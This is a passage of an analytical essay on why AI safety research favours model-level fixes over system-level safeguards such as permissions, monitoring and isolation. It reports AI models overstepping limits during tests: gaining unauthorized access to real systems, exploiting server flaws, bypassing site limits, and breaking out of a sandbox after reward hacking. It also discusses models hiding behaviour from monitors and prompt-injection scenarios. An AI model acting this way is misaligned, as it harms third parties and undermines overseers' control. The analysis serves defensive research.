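In ten of the 13 papers, the researchers had tried to test their defense properly with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, but the attack was too weak. Often the defense had only made the gradient hard to follow. The usual attack then got stuck and the model appeared robust, although a slightly different attack could still find altered images that fooled it. Carlini and two other colleagues had found the same flaw in most of the defenses at ICLR 2018, and the newer papers argued at length that their own defenses didn't have it.

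Carlini's team picked defenses that looked interesting, so their result isn't an estimate of how many published defenses fail. Carlini thought there was a good case that testing had improved, because earlier authors often hadn't tried to break their own defenses at all. But he worried about how often leading conferences accepted broken defenses.

One reason he gave was a shortage of qualified reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between 50 and 100 papers on such defenses. If half of the available reviewers could spot a weak test and each paper got four of them at random, (1/2)⁴ of the papers, or about 6%, would have no reviewer who could spot one. That would be about three to six papers per conference. The true share of qualified reviewers is unknown and may well have been lower than half.

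Authors also have little reason to find the flaw themselves. After six months of work on a defense, they could spend another month attacking it. If the attack fails, the paper becomes a little more convincing, but reviewers may not have asked for the extra evidence. If it succeeds, they lose the paper, because conferences rarely accept a report that the authors' own idea didn't work. Carlini thought that people with limited time neglect work whose best possible outcome is a negative result, and he didn't accuse anyone of cheating.

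A bad defense does most of its harm after its authors have received credit for it. Other researchers spend months breaking it or build on it without knowing that it fails, and a company that relies on it may expose its users. But breaking someone else's defense can also be good for a career. The paper on the ICLR 2018 defenses appeared at ICML and is among the 100 that Birhane and colleagues studied.

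This incentive doesn't by itself favor model-level fixes, because a team that builds a classifier to screen inputs has the same reasons to use weak tests. But weak tests, such as fixed lists of old attacks, exaggerate the strength of learned defenses more than that of simple rules.

Carlini's complaint about scope applies more directly to system-level safeguards. He thought a defense could only get accepted by claiming to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that good papers on defenses against a narrower kind of attacker kept getting rejected. Most permission schemes are narrow. For example, blocking outgoing mail stops the theft of files by email but doesn't prevent a false summary. If reviewers still hold the attitude Carlini described, researchers who are honest about these limits are at a disadvantage. However, his account comes from one expert's experience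 in 2020 and concerns defenses for image classifiers.

### Would putting ideas first help?

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that the field is split between chasing benchmark scores and proving theorems about unrealistically simple models. He says reviewers also apply a "complexity premium", treating large models and intricate theory as more serious than a simple experiment that isolates one cause. He gives arguments and examples for this but doesn't measure it.

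His alternative is to judge a paper by its idea, meaning a claim about how a learning system works. Authors would predict what pattern should appear if the idea is right, then design an experiment to look for it. For example, a method called mixup trains a model on blends of two images. If the blends make the model behave more smoothly between examples, its outputs should change roughly in a straight line as one image fades into the other. A researcher can check this on a modest computer without setting a record.

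Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal would make it easier to publish simple experiments, which might help someone proposing a simple safeguard. But all three of his main examples concern how models behave during or after training, and a claim about which permissions an assistant needs isn't obviously a claim about how a learning system works. Conferences could adopt his proposal in full and still favor research on models.

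### Where system-level work does get published

Some conferences make more room for known methods. Woods pointed to the applied track at KDD, a data mining conference, which in 2018 invited papers reporting insights into data and the performance of working systems. The security conference IEEE S&P has a track for systematizations of knowledge. Both tracks still require originality. KDD's required a "novel artifact that has real users", and IEEE S&P's requires an important new viewpoint or a convincing new taxonomy, among other things.

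Machine learning researchers also have a conference on building systems, MLSys, which began in 2018 as SysML and brings them together with people who work on hardware, compilers and databases. Much of its program is about making models faster and cheaper to train and run. MLSys is good evidence that the field can treat engineering as research, but it is weaker evidence about safeguards, because safety improvements often lack the obvious performance score that speed improvements have.

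Critics can publish arguments in position-paper tracks without proposing a new method. ICML accepted Diaz-Rodriguez's paper and the one by Rando's group in 2026. These tracks can help change what researchers think is worth doing, but they don't reward anyone for building and testing a safeguard.

The main conferences accept system-level work. In 2024, NeurIPS published AgentDojo, including its tool filter, in its datasets and benchmarks track. ICML's 2026 program included Jain's study of adaptive attackers, part of which compared different software around the same model. Silva's count includes other system-level papers. But a count of accepted papers can't show whether system-level work is less likely to be accepted than model-level work.

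### What would settle the question

The small share of system-level papers could have at least three causes. Referees might reject them more often, researchers might send them to security conferences, or few people might write them. Only the first would be direct evidence of bias in reviewing, and no study so far has separated it from the other two.

ICLR's public records allow a fairly good test of whether the conference favors model-level work. Researchers could take every safety paper submitted over several years, label it as model-level or system-level from the abstract, and compare acceptance rates. They would need people to check the labels and should exclude papers on attacks or interpretability. They could also check whether reviewers complain about a lack of novelty more often in system-level papers than in model-level papers with similar scores for soundness and presentation.

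If ICLR accepted 32% of model-level submissions and 20% of system-level ones, the test would need roughly 500 model-level and 140 system-level submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2024 and 2025 conferences may not have enough, but ICLR reviewed over 19,000 papers for 2026, so combining the three years might provide enough.

Equal acceptance rates for system-level and model-level papers wouldn't rule out reviewer bias. Researchers who expect a hostile reception may submit only their strongest system-level papers, which could do as well as average model-level papers despite some bias. Researchers could survey their peers about where they sent their work and why, and could follow rejected ICLR papers to see whether security conferences later accepted them. A better approach would be an experiment, similar to those NeurIPS ran on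 its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021, that sends the same system-level papers to a committee of machine learning researchers and a committee of security researchers.

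## What researchers in each discipline are taught

Researchers write and review papers by standards they began to learn as students. Machine learning students learn to make a model right as often as possible, whereas security students learn to expect an attacker to search for the cases where it goes wrong. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether a safeguard is any good, which might help explain why machine learning researchers concentrate on the model.

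### Average case and worst case

A machine learning course usually begins with a distribution, a source of examples in which some kinds are more common than others. Students train a model on examples from the distribution, then measure its average error on new examples from the same source. If the error is too high, they collect more data, use a larger model or improve the optimization. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that designers of almost all learning algorithms assumed a model would be used on the same distribution it was trained on.

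That assumption works well for translating text or playing Go, but it fails when someone deliberately picks the inputs. Papernot's example is an insurer's model that sorts applicants into three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If the insurer enters the records of a nearsighted patient, none of the categories fits, but the model still returns one of them. Someone who wants a wrong answer can search for inputs like this.

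A security course starts with the attacker. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a model's output f(x) is when the correct output is y. Machine learning students try to reduce the average loss over the data distribution, while security students worry about the maximum loss over every input an attacker could send, which can be large even when the average is tiny.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to make the email assistant forward private files. On average, that is excellent. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries gets through at least once with probability

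1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries. To keep the risk over 100 tries down to 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always treats the same message the same way and blocks it once, it will block all 100 copies, so an attacker who keeps resending it does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than predicted, as the experiments with adaptive attackers suggest.

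If the filter blocked spam instead, 100 attempts would let about one unwanted message through, and the average would describe the problem well. The average is misleading when one successful attack exposes the user's files. Security experts also consider costs. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that practical security balances the cost of protection against the cost of recovery.

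### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Much of what security students learn about limiting damage goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. According to a cover note on a 1974 draft, they wrote the paper as a tutorial, partly for an MIT course.

Saltzer and Schroeder called security "a negative kind of requirement". An airline can book a seat to show that its reservation system works. To show that nobody can get the passenger list without permission, it would have to anticipate every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious.

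Under least privilege, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats but can't print the passenger list, so a request for the list has to go to someone with more authority. This limits the harm from a mistake. It also shortens any investigation of misuse, because fewer programs had the access.

A reference monitor's job is complete mediation, which means checking every access, including accesses during startup, crash recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's permissions may have changed since.

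They also wanted the mechanism that enforces the rules to be as small and simple as possible. Security engineers call the parts of a system that its security depends on the trusted computing base. People have to inspect these parts line by line, because ordinary use seldom reveals a flaw that lets an intruder in. A test set taken from ordinary use will usually miss such flaws too, which is a problem for people trained in machine learning.

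Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse everything that no rule permits. This helps explain why security engineers distrust safeguards that try to recognize bad behavior. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate and users complain, but a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. Refusal training and screening classifiers are closer to a list of forbidden actions.

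### From shared computers to learned models

Papernot looked for a machine learning equivalent of each principle, and some of the results are system-level safeguards. For least privilege, a company could run its model on encrypted data without being able to read it, and the system could lose access to its training data after training. For complete mediation, software could check each request before releasing the model's answer, though this is hard for services, such as search engines, that barely verify who is asking.

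The small trusted core is harder to reproduce in machine learning because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer can read a short program. Software testers often count how many lines of a program their tests have run, but this count is of little use for a model because almost every prediction runs all of the lines. Papernot also thought that many security problems come from the training methods themselves, so fixing them means changing how models learn. Papernot gives adversarial training, a model-level fix, as one example of a simple, effective mechanism.

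Worst-case thinking, then, doesn't always lead away from the model. Papernot's best example of a rigorous guarantee is differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Let M be the training procedure, d and d′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

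A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is close to zero, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without that person's record, so an attacker can learn very little about the person from the model, whatever else the attacker knows. Developers achieve this protection by changing how they train the model.

### The principles and AI agents

Two papers from 2025 apply the same principles to AI agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called AgentSandbox. One agent keeps the user's personal details and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the software creates a temporary agent, gives it only the details it needs and deletes it afterwards, so a planted instruction can't affect later tasks. A firewall with fixed rules checks every message in and out.

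On AgentDojo, the simulated office that can test both kinds of defense, attacks succeeded an average of 4.3% of the time against AgentSandbox, compared with about 44% against an unprotected agent. (The paper's text gives 58.8% for the unprotected agent, but that is the average of a different column in its table.) The share of ordinary requests completed fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.0%. Zhang and colleagues used one standard attack and did not adapt it to the defense, so these figures probably make AgentSandbox look better than it is. Some of its checks also depend on prompts to a language model, so they are not the small, predictable core that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

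In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) focus more on where the principles stop working. In many agents, the trusted core includes the model, which behaves correctly only with some probability. The researchers suspect that a provable defense may be impossible for such agents.

Least-privilege rules are hard to write for an agent whose tasks keep changing, as with the email assistant, and risky to update partway through a conversation. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agent needs access only to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. But by then its input may contain a stranger's text, which could influence any model that chooses the new permissions. Clearing the agent's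 memory first would be safe but would throw away useful work.

Complete mediation is hard to apply to browser agents because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. The ceLLMate system instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, which differ between the two actions. A machine learning researcher who knows the security principles well may still have good reason to doubt that they will transfer easily to agents.

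### The bitter lesson

Machine learning has its own influential lesson about design, which makes people suspicious of hand-built structure. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge seems the best way to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and researchers using general methods overtake the rest.

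The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. Sutton describes similar reversals in speech recognition and computer vision. These four successes are among the most important in the field, though they don't prove a general law.

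A researcher who accepts Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" might compare an email assistant's filters, fixed plans and dozens of rules to hand-coded chess knowledge. They might expect these safeguards to help for a year or two, then become pointless once a better model can recognize a planted instruction by itself. This is an inference, since the essay doesn't discuss safety or the software around a model.

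That comparison is fair for some safeguards. A list of suspicious phrases is a handwritten description of attacks, and a learned classifier will probably beat it. A fixed plan may also prevent a capable agent from finding a better one. But a rule against sending private files to strangers records what the owner allows, not how the model should think. More computation can't reveal what the owner allows if the owner has never said, and cheaper computation also helps attackers.

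### What practitioners know about attacks

Most studies of what people know about attacks on machine learning concern industry staff, not researchers. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organizations reported a working knowledge of these attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defenses, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

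Many of the security staff assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks, because they expected large companies to have tested their software.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few companies defend their models. They recruited on a freelancing website and didn't mention security in the advertisement. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defense in place. One participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields."

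Three participants had covered these attacks at university, but none of them could describe a concrete defense. No one had come across the subject in an online course, and employers' required security training mostly covered topics such as passwords and phishing. But one participant, who worked for a defense contractor, took the attacks seriously because they came up all the time at work.

Mink and colleagues warn against generalizing from such a small sample. Their results also don't explain a preference for model-level fixes, because someone who has never heard of adversarial examples won't use adversarial training either.

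*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between background and attitude more directly, but with only 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with security education (p = 0.017) and security work experience (p = 0.035). The associations with machine learning education (p = 0.101) and machine learning work experience (p = 0.056) did not meet the usual cutoff of p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if none exists.

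This is very weak evidence of a difference between the disciplines. The p-values, 0.035 and 0.056, are close, though only the first is below the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues ran six such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the cutoff to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison.

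### Mistakes in security papers

Security researchers also make mistakes when they use machine learning. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, all from the four big security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem adequately. In 73%, the researchers trained or tuned their models using information they wouldn't have in practice.

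More than half of the papers had an inappropriate threat model, which in this audit meant neglecting attacks on the researchers' own learned system. A security education ought to prevent this mistake in particular.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much such mistakes can affect results. They trained a detector for malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google Play, it caught only 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to tell app stores apart.

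Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied all agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems. The audit suggests that many security researchers could use more of what a good machine learning course teaches about data and testing. It can't show which discipline is more careful, because it didn't include machine learning papers for comparison.

### Does training determine what people study?

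None of these studies follows people from their courses into research. Even a strong link between education and research topic would be hard to interpret, because people who enjoy thinking about attackers are probably more likely to study security. A better test would take students from before and after a university made a security course compulsory and compare what they went on to publish.

Some evidence suggests that education matters less than critics might expect. Security researchers helped establish the narrow problem of small changes to images, and some now build model-level defenses against prompt injection. Raff and colleagues mention a 2022 paper that compared attacks on machine learning with established cybersecurity frameworks but still considered only defenses based on machine learning, not changes to the larger system.

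Incentives could produce the same pattern. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. They blamed incentives that encourage a fixation on small gains in performance scores. Such incentives would affect even researchers with extensive security training. They also called for closer collaboration between the two disciplines and warned companies not to hand AI vulnerabilities to existing security teams without training those teams further. Education probably affects which safeguards people think of first, but there is little evidence that it decides what they work on.

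Some students now learn about both model-level fixes and system-level safeguards. In spring 2026, the computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley included a series on AI. In *AI Security Lecture 4*, Popa (2026) presented retraining, classifiers and AI monitors alongside permissions, human approval and least privilege. Popa wrote on the retraining slide that "in-model defenses do not currently suffice", and suggested measuring how many attempts an attacker needs as well as the share of attempts that succeed.

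The lecture also covered the limits of permissions. An assistant asked to buy the best burger under $20 needs the payment tool, so a dishonest website could get it to pay $100 unless a rule capped the price. Popa gave only an introduction to retraining, telling students that they didn't need to understand the details. The lecture suggests that security teaching is changing at one university, but machine learning students may still hear much less about permissions.

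## How AI companies divide safety work and control access

Even researchers who know both machine learning and security can study only what they can access. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result. But a company keeps its usage logs, filters and permission rules on its own servers, and outsiders learn about them mainly from what the company chooses to publish. This limited access could lead university researchers to study models even if they would rather work on the surrounding software.

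### What outsiders can study

In their comparison of company and university research, Strauss and colleagues also argue that only the companies have the logs of what users asked, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Outsiders can pay to send requests to a model, but this often doesn't reveal the internals that matter for safety, and academics who work with a company typically need its approval to publish. They conclude that independent checks of a company's safety claims are nearly impossible, and point out that drugs, cars and aircraft go through independent testing while AI has no equivalent.

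Strauss and colleagues didn't measure any of this, for instance by asking researchers which projects they had dropped for lack of data. One of their measurements fits the argument rather badly. They searched for papers on high-stakes uses and failures of AI products, such as medical advice, persuasion and invented facts, and found that these made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. If missing data were the main obstacle, companies should publish more of this work than universities do. Strauss and colleagues answer that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down problems with their own products. That seems plausible, but it makes companies' willingness to publish at least as important as outsiders' access.

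Outsiders sometimes can't tell that a safeguard is operating. In June 2026, when people building their own AI used Anthropic's model Fable 5, a safeguard sent some of their requests to a less capable model without notifying them. After researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible (Fortune, 2026). In a statement to Fortune, the company apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. Before the change, an academic testing Fable 5 on AI development could have been measuring a different model without knowing it.

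Outsiders can study only the records that a company decides to release. After analyzing security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic published a transcript so others could build on its work.

Governments can get more access to models than academics can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off so that the institute could measure the model's capabilities, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off, so they can't easily tell how much of a model's good behavior comes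 from the model and how much from the software around it.

Academics can still design permission schemes without access to companies' deployed systems. They can run an open-weight model in AgentDojo's simulated office and test any rules they like. But they won't learn how often busy customers click through an approval prompt, or how many real attackers give up after losing an account. Lack of access therefore probably explains why so few safety papers use data from deployed systems (0.8% in Silva's count), but it explains the shortage of papers on permissions much less well.

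### Who does what at Anthropic

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes the company's response and partly shows how it divides safety work.

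The alignment investigation examined why the models had behaved as they did. Its preliminary finding was that they may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, because they had been told in their instructions that everything was simulated, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In separate work on containment, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before the software carries it out, and alerts a person. The post also mentions a security team, product teams, and teams that check the quality of training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice during reinforcement learning.

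These boundaries can change quickly. In early April, before the incidents, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to harden the company's defenses. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

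A company that can do this in a few months isn't trapped by machine learning researchers' disdain for access controls. But the staff came from other jobs and went back to them, which suggests that the company had been assigning too few people to security. Anthropic says that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. During the effort, it also largely overlooked evaluations by outside partners, where the July incidents happened.

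### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes both kinds of work. It addresses how to prevent severe harm from future AI systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan concentrates on misuse, where a person deliberately uses the AI to do damage, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend.

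To prevent misuse, they would start with refusal training. They would also like to use unlearning, but say that nobody has yet made it work well enough. They would add monitoring and access restrictions around the model, such as offering a dangerous ability only to vetted users. They would test the combination by giving people who play the attacker extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than a test team can.

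The first line of defense against misalignment is again training. For the second, Shah and colleagues assume that the training has failed. Borrowing from computer security, they treat the AI as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who has a badge and a password but may be working against the company. The safeguards are those a company would use for such an employee, mainly close monitoring and limits on access.

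They also give a technical reason to keep monitoring separate from training. If developers penalize a model during training whenever the monitor catches it, the model may learn to hide its bad behavior, which would make the monitor useless. Anthropic had the same concern in 2026 when it added a monitor to its reinforcement learning environments, so it modified the monitor to give the model no incentive to evade it. The separation between the people who train models and the people who monitor them may therefore be partly deliberate.

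The plan is good evidence that a leading machine learning laboratory takes system-level safeguards seriously. One of its core contributors is Raluca Ada Popa, the security researcher who taught Berkeley students about the limits of in-model defenses. But Shah and colleagues call the plan exploratory, and they don't say how many people or how much computing power each line of defense gets. They also prefer measures that developers can easily add to current machine learning methods, because very powerful AI might arrive by 2030 and leave little time to prepare. That preference is sensible, but it might lead developers to choose another round of training over redesigning the surrounding software.

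### Work that doesn't become a paper

Companies have two good reasons to publish less about system-level safeguards than about training. The first is that much of the work on safeguards applies to only one product. Engineers who close unneeded accounts on Anthropic's servers make Anthropic safer, but they learn little that another laboratory could use, and a conference referee would rightly question the work's novelty.

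The second reason is that details can help attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude misused real websites. It leaves out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Developers have good reason to hide an unfixed flaw or the exact point at which a classifier raises an alarm, but they have less reason to hide what a system is permitted to do. Open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, requires a protection mechanism to work even when attackers know how it works. A rule that the email assistant can't write to strangers is just as strong after its designers publish it, so fear of helping attackers can't explain much of the silence about permissions.

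Anthropic's August post shows how differently model research and security work are published. The company had trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and none of the other models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. A separate research article describes this comparison in more detail. The post summarizes months of security work by a large group of engineers in six short points. A count of research papers would therefore miss the security work.

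Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count. Companies publish these documents about the safety of each new model, and they often describe the safeguards around it. Published papers therefore probably understate what companies do at the system level, although nobody knows by how much. Papers may understate model-level work too, because Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep research findings of all kinds to themselves.

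These reasons apply much less to universities, which rarely have a product to protect. Universities produced about two thirds of the safety and reliability papers in that collection. If their research also favors model-level fixes, company secrecy can't be the main cause of that preference.

### A system card for each model

Large developers make many of their safety decisions when they release a model. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff first test whether the model can do dangerous things. If it can't, they may conclude it needs no special safeguards. If it can, the company adds protection against theft of the weights and misuse of the product.

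The resulting evidence usually appears in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers tests of the model's safeguards, autonomous behavior, hacking ability and alignment, including how it acts in extreme scenarios. Despite its name, the card is about one model, and most of the tests measure what that model can do or tends to do.

This approach is practical because one model may end up in thousands of products, so a developer can test it once and learn something about all of them. Each release also gives the company a clear point at which it can still decide to withhold the model. But staff must keep producing evidence about models to meet each release deadline, while no comparable deadline requires anyone to check whether last year's permission rules still make sense.

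The tests can still lead to system-level safeguards. *Claude 4 You*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had activated two stricter standards with the launch of Claude Opus 4, one to make the weights harder to steal and one to limit misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted them as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

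Evidence tied to a release doesn't cover things that change between releases or happen elsewhere. Anthropic changed Fable 5's hidden fallback without releasing a new model. The July incidents depended on an outside evaluator's network setup, which no test of the model's abilities would have revealed. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months, along with separate incident reports. Its August 2026 risk report describes how the company monitors its own coding agents, a practice that isn't specific to any one model.

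### When another company builds the product

Many people use a model through a product that the model's developer didn't build. Suppose a small software company sells an email assistant that runs on a large developer's model. The company pays for access to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer controls the weights and any classifiers on its own servers. The small company decides which mailboxes the assistant can open, whether it can send mail and when a person has to approve an action.

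Strauss and colleagues say this arrangement explicitly makes the company that builds the product responsible for safety. The protections in an app such as ChatGPT may be missing when another company uses the same model through the API. Model developers offer guidance on adding them, but Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many companies follow it, or how well. Even Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations covered people who used its app but not business customers on the API.

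Some of a model developer's safeguards do carry over to other companies' products. Anthropic says its generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work. Such a classifier can recognize a request for malware, but it can't determine whether the user of another company's email assistant wanted a particular file sent to a particular accountant, because only the company that built the assistant could have asked the user.

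This division of control gives a large developer a good reason to prefer model-level fixes. By retraining the model once, it can protect the customers of every company that uses the model, even the careless companies, but it can't set permissions in software it doesn't run. A small company that uses the model usually can't change the weights much, so most of the safeguards available to it are permissions and approval steps. Small software companies also seldom write research papers, so the people with the most reason to work on permissions are probably among the least likely to publish anything about them.

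A large developer can still make system-level safeguards a condition of access. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. By default, the tests should run in an isolated environment with no internet access, which the organization should verify before every evaluation. The instructions to the model should state what is off limits, and a monitor should end any run that violates those limits. These practices don't apply to the far larger number of customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5.

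### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has also published detailed research on a system-level safeguard. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to build classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers write rules for which kinds of content to allow and forbid. A language model then uses these rules to generate many example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

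In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the product refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the computing cost of running it by 23.7%. That extra cost matters to a company that serves millions of people and could push it back towards training, which adds little or nothing to the cost of each answer.

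*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power. The system used about one fortieth of the computing power of a version that examined every exchange in full, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Part of it reads the main model's internal signals, so outsiders can build something similar for an open-weight model but not for Claude.

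This is strong evidence that companies don't neglect everything outside the model. But it is also the kind of system-level work that suits machine learning researchers best, so it would be more surprising if a company had published an equally thorough study of its approval prompts.

### Anthropic disconnects its tests

By October 2026 Anthropic had found more problems, which it considered much less severe than the hacking incidents. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

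Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a very blunt system-level safeguard. A model with no connection can't submit a form to a real website, whatever it has learned to do. In August the company had made isolation the default for hacking tests, and it now extended isolation to ordinary tasks such as looking things up.

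Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* that the suspension would last until Anthropic was confident it could control its agents. Syzov also reports that the company had acknowledged its alignment training wasn't yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Although Anthropic has invested heavily in alignment training, it was in effect saying that it couldn't rely on the model alone for these skills.

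A company can disconnect its tests from the internet for a few months, but doing the same with a product would be very hard because customers pay for agents that can search the web and fill in forms. Disconnecting the tests also makes them less realistic, since an agent that behaves well on a simulated website may behave differently on a real one. The suspension came after the incidents, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic handles an emergency than of how it had divided its effort beforehand.

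### Microsoft and the AI insider

The clearest corporate argument for system-level safeguards came from Microsoft, which builds models and also sells products that run on other companies' models. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* warned that some AI agents at work might turn against the organizations using them, and said proper controls could protect against this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in a post on X on October 10, 2026.

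*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Nadella's argument that companies should treat every advanced model, open-weight or closed, as an insider risk. He argues that nobody can trace a model's behavior to its training data or weights the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. In his view, any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, though he doesn't claim that models are malicious.

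Nadella argues that companies already know how to manage powerful employees by checking identities, limiting privileges and keeping logs. For AI, he says, the equivalent is to place controls outside the model that limit what it can reach and do. He also says that no model should check its own work, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In his view, a company that uses a model has its own responsibility, whatever assurances the model's provider gives.

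He also calls transparent reasoning by the model "non-negotiable", while accepting that nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful. That gives even someone who wants the controls outside the model a reason to study models.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells identity, logging and security software to the companies that would need more of it. The argument may still be right, and security researchers with nothing to sell have made a very similar one for years. But Microsoft's interest suggests that commercial incentives don't always favor model-level fixes. Companies that sell models benefit when customers believe the models are safe, but doubts about their safety increase demand for the software around them.

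## What funders pay for

University and nonprofit researchers depend heavily on grants. A funder usually begins with a call for proposals, which describes the research it wants. If most calls are for new training methods, researchers have a financial reason to propose those, even if they think limiting models' permissions would protect people better.

### How a call can steer research

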